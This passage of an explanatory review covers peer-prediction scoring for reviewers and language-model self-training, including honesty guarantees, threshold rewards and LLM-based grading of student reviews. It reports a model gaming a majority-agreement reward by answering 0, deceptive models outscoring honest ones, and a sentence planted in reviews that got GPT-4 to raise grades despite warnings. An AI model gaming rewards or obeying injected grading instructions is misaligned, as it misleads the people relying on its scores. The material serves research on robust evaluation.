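*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses pointwise mutual information to improve undamaged models. Three small models answer a mathematics question in random order, each seeing the answers before its own. The last answer serves as the group's combined answer. Each earlier model then acts as its own predictor and calculates r, which is how much its answer raises the log probability of the combined answer when the question is already in the prompt.

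The model then trains on its own answer, with a weight of 1 / (1 + e^(r/3)), which is 0.12 when r is 6 and 0.88 when r is −6. The last model trains on the combined answer, which it wrote itself.

Feng and colleagues tested this on simultaneous equations (SimulEq), harder problems with whole-number answers (MATH-500-Numeric) and arithmetic word problems (MultiArith). The table gives the three models' average change in accuracy, in percentage points, alongside two of the controls.

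| Training | SimulEq | MATH-500-Numeric | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-predictive self-training | +3.0 | +2.2 | +4.3 |
| Each model's own answers | −0.3 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Answers that match the majority | +0.1 | +0.2 | +1.2 |

The average gains are larger than those of either control on all three sets, but some gains for single models are small compared with the variation between training runs. One model reached 57.5% on the word problems, compared with 57.3% when it trained on its own answers, and both results varied by about three points between runs. The gains also levelled off over five rounds of training. The models were tested on the same questions they had trained on, although they hadn't seen the correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement carries over to new questions.

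It is also unclear why the method works. Training on an answer makes that answer more likely, yet the method gives the largest weight to the least informative answers, the opposite of what a reward for informative answers would do. Feng and colleagues describe the larger weight as a correction towards the combined answer, but only the last model trains on the combined answer directly. The gain might come just from training on answers that a model wrote after seeing other models' attempts. Neither control tests this. A control that kept the sequence of models but weighted every answer equally would show whether the peer-prediction score contributes anything.

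### Replacing the peers with repeated runs

A developer may have only one model that can attempt the questions. In *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, Robertson proposes running that model several times on the same task, but warns against simply measuring how well the runs agree.

His example is like the earlier one in which two reviewers judge a good or bad paper. The answer to a task is a fair coin toss, X, and each run gets it right with probability 1 − e, independently of the others, so two runs disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). Errors in both runs lower their rate of agreement, while only a run's own errors lower the information it gives about X.

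| Accuracy of each run | Information about the task in one run | Information shared by two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.020 | 0.0008 |
| 80% | 0.193 | 0.066 |
| 95% | 0.495 | 0.379 |

Agreement between runs understates their information about the task most when the model is weak. At 60% accuracy, a run contains about 25 times as much information about the task as about another run.

To estimate the larger number, Robertson runs the model once on a random task and keeps the answer. He then counts how many further runs on the same task it takes to get that answer again (s), and how many runs on new random tasks it takes to get it (n). The score is

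(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(s − 1)),

where a sum is zero if the answer recurs on the first try. If an event has probability p, the sum for its waiting time averages −ln p. The score therefore averages the logarithm of how much more likely the answer is on this task than on a random one. In the example with 80% accuracy, a right answer scores ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 on average and a wrong one scores ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. Weighted by how often they occur, these give exactly 0.193, although nobody has told the developer which answers are right.

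With m possible answers, a score takes at most 1 + 2m runs on average, though the number of runs for any single score has no upper limit. The coin example takes five runs per score on average. The scores are also noisy, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 in the example. Estimating the 0.193 with a standard error of 0.05 would take about 500 tasks, or 2,500 runs.

Robertson also gives a version for another measure of information that needs fewer runs. It repeats the task once and pays −1 if the answers differ. If they match, it runs new tasks until one gives the same answer, then pays n − 1, where n is the number of new tasks run. This takes 3.4 runs on average in the example. But if the model always identifies a task whose answer comes up only 1% of the time, the average payment is 1 and the standard deviation is at least 10.

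Written answers almost never recur word for word, so a second model has to group answers that count as the same. If it matches A with B and B with C, it must also match A with C. Grouping can remove differences in wording without losing information, but overly broad groups also remove real content. With 1,000 groups, one score could take about 2,000 runs. Robertson's results are mathematical, and he reports no experiments with language models.

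### Informative answers can be wrong

A model that always gives the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions would get the highest possible score under Robertson's method, because reversing every answer loses no information. Judging answers literally helps against a lone reviewer who reverses her verdicts, but it doesn't help here because every run of the model reverses the answer in the same way.

Information about a task also differs from information about its solution. The two are the same in the coin example, but a model that answered "17 + 25" by repeating both numbers would reveal more about the question than one that answered "42". Qiu and colleagues remove much of this problem by giving the predictor the question.

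Their theorem still doesn't guarantee truth. It defines honesty as reporting one's own answer, which may be mistaken. The proof also allows a tie, because the scores don't change if every model disguises its answers in the same reversible way and the predictor adjusts. The experiments test this only to a limited extent, because the researchers told the deceptive models to be convincing but didn't tell them to follow a common rule. When two or more of the four models were deceptive, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral predictor still gave them higher scores than the honest ones. With the 360-million-parameter predictor, honest models generally scored higher, but the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

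A better predictor may not solve this problem, as the puzzle of the rolling circle shows. To reward the person who answers 4, the predictor has to treat "4" as a sign that the puzzle is tricky and that others will say 3. If it takes the answer literally, it will predict another 4, and the only correct answer will lose points. But the predictor has to take answers literally to penalize a model that consistently reverses them. Showing it three earlier answers from each model may help it identify an expert, but may also help it recover the original answers of a model that reverses them, which could let that model avoid the penalty.

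In their slides, Qiu and colleagues raise two further problems. One model may have information that the others lack, and models may collude. They propose using a large and diverse group of models to address both problems, but call this more of a heuristic than a robust solution.

A model can earn a reward for plain agreement by giving the same answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model rewarded for matching the majority of its own answers. After 846 training steps, it gave 0 as the final answer to two unrelated science questions and received the full reward, although its reasoning had reached the correct answers. Mutual information would not reward answering 0 every time, but it could still reward a shared rule, such as always answering with the first number in the question.

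Agreement can still be a good guide early in training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on training with unreliable rewards, cites a case in which only 37% of majority answers were correct but 92% of rewards were. Wrong answers differed from one another, so they rarely matched a wrong majority answer, and most correctly earned no reward. Training can make answers more alike, so that wrong answers match more often and get rewarded. In another run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

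None of these failures came from peer prediction, but a developer who tracked only a peer-prediction score could miss a similar one. Qiu and colleagues and Feng and colleagues could measure gains in accuracy only because their questions had answer keys. A limited outside check may be enough to prevent such failures. In one study that *Checking the Checkers* reviews, requiring a formal proof of the majority answer worked about as well as using the correct answers. In another, obtaining correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose problems at random.

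## Could these scores be used to reward real reviewers?

Lu and colleagues suggest that an editor could reward good reviews by rescaling their scores into payments. But they tested the scores only on existing reviews, whose writers weren't trying to earn a high score.

Instructors have tried such rewards for numerical reports. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2021) describes an artificial intelligence course at the Swiss university EPFL in which students graded quizzes for extra credit. Students whose credit came from a peer-prediction score graded more accurately than those whose credit came from simpler schemes. The trial didn't establish whether they worked harder or just reported more honestly. The paper also cites an experiment in which participants exploited peer prediction by coordinating on uninformative reports.

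### When a reward has a threshold

The honesty guarantees assume that every extra point is worth the same to the reviewer. This is reasonable if the editor pays a fixed sum per point. But the editor might instead give a badge for a high score or stop inviting reviewers with low scores, and a student may care only about the letter grade. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) points out that honesty may then no longer be the best strategy.

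Suppose the editor drops anyone whose average GEM score over ten papers is below zero. An honest reviewer in the two-valued example has a positive expected score, but her average over ten papers falls below zero 19% of the time. A reviewer who submits ten empty reviews scores zero, so is never dropped.

A bonus for high scores can instead reward gambling. The Peer Truth Serum, an older mechanism for choices from a short list, pays a reviewer for matching a peer's answer. The payment is one divided by the answer's usual frequency, so matching on a rare answer pays more. Suppose each reviewer calls 20% of papers "bad", and both call the same paper "bad" 10% of the time. A match on "bad" then pays 5 and a match on "good" pays 1.25.

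| Strategy | Average payment | Chance of a payment above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Read and report honestly | 1.38 | 10% |
| Say "bad" every time | 1.00 | 20% |

An honest reviewer earns more than one who never opens the paper if the editor pays per point. But if she gives a prize for any score above 2, the reviewer who never opens the paper wins twice as often as the honest one.

### Honesty that survives any threshold

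Zhang and colleagues propose a stronger requirement. Assuming that the peer is honest, a score S is stochastically dominant-truthful if

P(S ≥ t when honest) ≥ P(S ≥ t under any other strategy)

for every threshold t. Honesty is then the best strategy for any reward that rises with the score, including badges and letter grades. They found no existing peer-prediction mechanism that meets this requirement without strong assumptions about how the reports are related.

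Any truthful score with a known minimum and maximum can be converted into a chance of winning a lottery. The chance rises linearly from zero at the lowest possible score to 100% at the highest. Miller and colleagues had already suggested this for reviewers who dislike risk. In the two-valued example, an honest reviewer wins 68% of the time, someone who submits an empty page wins 59% of the time, and someone who always says "good" wins 50% of the time. Because the only possible outcomes are winning and losing, any reviewer who wants the reward does best by being honest, whatever their attitude to risk.

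The lottery adds luck, which Zhang and colleagues measure as a loss of sensitivity. Sensitivity is how fast the average score rises with effort, divided by the score's standard deviation. If the editor pays for simple agreement on 100 questions and replaces the total with one lottery ticket, sensitivity falls to a tenth of what it was. She can recover part of the loss by splitting the questions into K groups, drawing a ticket for each group and averaging the results, which makes sensitivity √K times that of a single ticket.

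They also devised a mechanism for reports with two possible values, called enforced agreement, that needs no lottery. The editor decides in advance how many times each answer must occur, say five "good" and five "bad" in ten papers. If a reviewer says "good" seven times, the editor changes two of these at random to "bad" and then pays for each match with the peer. The reviewer therefore gains nothing by overusing the popular answer. The guarantee holds whenever the two reviewers' answers are positively correlated, but it fails for most kinds of reports with three or more values.

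In simulations based on real labels of chemical compounds, enforced agreement was the most sensitive mechanism with the guarantee, except when the two answers were almost equally common. Combined with a threshold bonus, it also cost the least for a given level of effort, even compared with mechanisms that pay per point. Threshold bonuses can therefore save money if the score is safe to use with them.

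The proofs cover only answers chosen from a short list. The lottery could in principle be used for text, but it needs a score with upper and lower limits. GEM has no lower limit, and cutting off extreme scores could change which review has the highest expected score. TVD-MI would fit because it always lies between −1 and 1. The specific review from the earlier example, which averages 0.7, would win 85% of the time, and the generic one 50%. The editor would need about twice as many papers to measure a reviewer who writes such specific reviews as precisely as with the original score. The lottery also keeps any weakness of that score, so if padding can raise the average TVD-MI by 0.1, it raises the chance of winning by five percentage points.

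Even this stronger guarantee doesn't cover rankings, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a reviewer and her rival always get the same score, which is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so neither ever wins outright. If a manipulation lowers her chance of a 1 to 45% but makes her score independent of her rival's, she beats him 22.5% of the time. Her chance of winning the prize rises even though her average score falls.

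### Whether the better reviewer gets the larger reward

A reviewer will want the reward she actually receives to match the quality of her work, even if the mechanism would reward her fairly on average over many repetitions. Burrell and Schoenebeck note that an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F is not the same as a B. They use the term "measurement integrity" for a mechanism's ability to give rewards that measure the quality of each person's reports.

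The two-valued example does poorly by this standard. Over five papers, a reviewer who always says "good" gets a higher GEM score than an honest reviewer 18% of the time and ties another 21% of the time.

Burrell and Schoenebeck measured the problem in simulated courses with 500 students, who each graded four submissions per assignment on a scale from 0 to 10. Because the simulation set the true grades, they could compare each student's reward with her actual accuracy. The best results came from simple baselines that reward a student for being close to an estimate of the true grade, such as the average of the four graders' grades. Most peer-prediction mechanisms did much worse. Kong's mechanism needs only a fixed number of tasks, but with eleven possible grades that number is 22 shared submissions, so as expected it gave everyone zero until they modified it.

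They repeated the test with 10,857 peer grades from four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University. The results were noisier, but the same baselines came first on average.

However, the baselines were also easy to exploit. In the simulations, a student could improve her rank by reporting a grade halfway between her own judgement and the expected class average. Peer prediction combined with a statistical model of each grader's bias and reliability offered the best compromise. One version ranked students fairly well, and none of the strategies Burrell and Schoenebeck tried against it improved a student's average rank.

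Xu and colleagues found a similar trade-off for text, where LLM judges agreed best with human graders but were the easiest to manipulate. The text scores are also far from fair for a single paper, since an editor who paid according to GSPPM scores would pay more for GPT-4's review than for the human one about 36% of the time.

Fairness also limits the use of lotteries. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that sensitivity and measurement integrity rise and fall together, so a lottery that protects honesty at every threshold also makes the rewards less fair.

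### The reviewer who finds what everyone else missed

Lu and colleagues start from the intuition that more insightful reports agree more closely with one another. But the most valuable insight may be one that only one reviewer had, such as noticing a gap in a proof.

The next table uses invented numbers to show how large the problem could be. It assumes the predictor's probabilities are correct and treats each remark separately.

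| Remark | Peers who make it about this paper | Peers who make it about papers in general | Average gain under GEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proof has a gap | 10% | 1% | 0.14 |
| The introduction is badly written | 60% | 20% | 0.38 |

Reporting the gap raises the reviewer's score on average, because the predictor then assigns a higher probability to a peer mentioning it, and one peer in ten does. But the other nine don't, and the reviewer's score then falls by 0.10. Reporting the bad introduction raises the score nearly three times as much, although the gap may be enough to reject the paper. The score depends on how many people would notice a problem, not on how important it is.

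An inaccurate predictor could make things worse. If it predicts that half of the peers will confirm the gap, the reviewer loses 0.22 on average by mentioning it. She would do better to leave out her best finding, especially if the editor drops reviewers with low scores.

Using more peers makes the reward depend less on luck. With ten peers instead of one, the chance that at least one of them found the gap rises from 10% to 65%. But the average gain from pointing out the gap is still 0.14, so the remark about the bad introduction still earns a larger reward on average.

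Using experts as peers raises the average score for a finding. Suppose an expert would mention the gap in this paper 60% of the time, and mentions such gaps 6% of the time in general. If the predictor is told that the peer is an expert, a reviewer who reports the gap earns 1.04 on average. The editor then has to find such experts and give them a reason to be careful.

The editor could also have an expert check some reviews directly. The expert would only have to confirm the gap the reviewer pointed out, which is usually much easier than finding it. A true finding would then earn credit no matter how few people would have made it. To save time, she could check one paper in ten and multiply the reward by ten. The average reward would stay the same, but nine out of ten lone discoveries would go unrewarded.

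Adding peer prediction to spot checks may not reduce the number of checks needed for honest reporting. Burrell and Schoenebeck cite Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, who found that it increased that number in a simple model. One likely reason is that peer prediction rewards reviewers who all take the same shortcut, so the checks have to outweigh that reward too.

### Scoring against an instructor's review

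If a trusted person has already reviewed an item, a language model can compare the other reviews with hers. *ElicitationGPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) develops this approach for courses in which students review each other's homework. The instructor's review serves as the correct answer, so this is not peer prediction.

GPT-4 first condenses the instructor's reviews of all submissions for one assignment into a list of points, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct. It then records whether each review is positive or negative on each point, and the frequency of each opinion gives its starting probability. Next, GPT-4 reads a student's review and marks each point as positive, negative or not mentioned. Counting opinions works here because many submissions answer the same question and contain the same mistakes, but it fails for free text in general.

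Suppose the instructor finds the base case wrong in one submission out of five. The score for this point is as follows.

| Student's review | Instructor finds it wrong | Instructor finds it correct |
|---|---|---|
| Base case is wrong | 1 | 0.375 |
| Base case is correct | 0 | 0.625 |
| Doesn't mention it | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A student who knows the answer averages 0.7. One who hasn't read the submission averages 0.5 whether she always writes "wrong", always writes "correct" or says nothing, so guessing gains her nothing. (*ElicitationGPT* prints the two scores for wrong answers the other way round, which would reward always writing "correct". The table uses the order that makes the rule truthful.)

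Wu and Hartline prove that honesty is best if the language model reads every review correctly and each student either knows the answer to a point or knows nothing about it. They also prove that, however inaccurate the model is, a student who hasn't looked at the submission can't score higher on average than she would by writing "I don't know". Her text doesn't depend on which of the instructor's reviews it is compared with, so even if the model misreads it badly, it amounts to a fixed guess.

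Wu and Hartline tested the method on 628 student reviews from two undergraduate algorithms classes and a graduate class on mechanism design. They averaged each student's scores over the term and compared the resulting ranking with rankings based on the instructor's grades for the reviews and on overall course grades. The table shows the rank correlations for the version of the method they found most consistent. This version scores only the two topics with the most points, to avoid rewarding easy remarks about typos or length.

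| Class | Students | ElicitationGPT and instructor's grades | GPT-4 as judge and instructor's grades | ElicitationGPT and course grades | GPT-4 as judge and course grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms 1 | 23 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Algorithms 2 | 24 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Mechanism design | 12 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.43 |

The instructor's own grades for the written reviews correlated with course grades at only 0.47 to 0.55. Wu and Hartline take this as evidence that ElicitationGPT is less noisy than the instructor, but the classes are too small to confirm it. With 12 students, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.59 runs from about 0 to 0.9. Course grades also measure much more than reviewing. The method also needs a capable model, since replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 lowered the correlation with the instructor's grades from 0.65 to 0.18 in one algorithms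 class and to 0.11 in the other.

GPT-4 was easy to manipulate as a judge. Wu and Hartline added a sentence to each review telling the model to give a slightly higher grade. They had warned the model about such tricks and told it to give manipulated reviews a zero, but grades still rose by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Fitting the score to the instructor's grades

ElicitationGPT uses a fixed formula to set what each point is worth, so a remark about layout can count as much as one about a false proof. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) learns these values from an instructor's grades instead. Each point has six values, one for each combination of the student's three possible reports and the instructor's two. A program chooses them to bring the reviews' total scores as close as possible to the instructor's grades, while keeping honesty the best strategy.

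They used the 516 reviews from the same two algorithms classes, with Gemini 2.5 as the language model. For individual reviews, the fitted score had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the instructor's grades, compared with 0.30 for a version of ElicitationGPT that weights all points equally. Its typical error was 1.3 points out of 10, versus 1.9 for giving every review the average grade. In one assignment they examined, points about correctness affected the score more than points about clarity, which had little effect. This is probably what an instructor would want.

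Each assignment has only about 23 graded reviews, and each point adds six numbers to fit, so part of this agreement may come from fitting noise. A new assignment also needs new points and new grades. The instructor can get the grades from an LLM judge, but she still has to review the submissions. The fitted score followed the judge's grades about as well as it followed hers.

Scoring students against the instructor's review removes several weaknesses of peer prediction. Students gain nothing by agreeing to include an odd sentence or by copying the same mistake from a language model, because their reviews are no longer scored against each other. But a student who finds an error that the instructor missed still gets no credit. ElicitationGPT counts the instructor's silence as approval, so the student scores as if she were wrong. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* treats silence as no information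 and scores her as if the answer were unknown. Neither method has anyone check the homework to see whether she was right.

The arrangement suits a course better than a conference. Six to eight students reviewed each homework submission, so an instructor could score all of them by writing one review. A conference paper may have only three or four reviewers, and an expert's review takes about as much work as another good review. Papers also don't all answer the same question, so an editor can't count how often each flaw occurs and would again have to rely on a language model's estimates.
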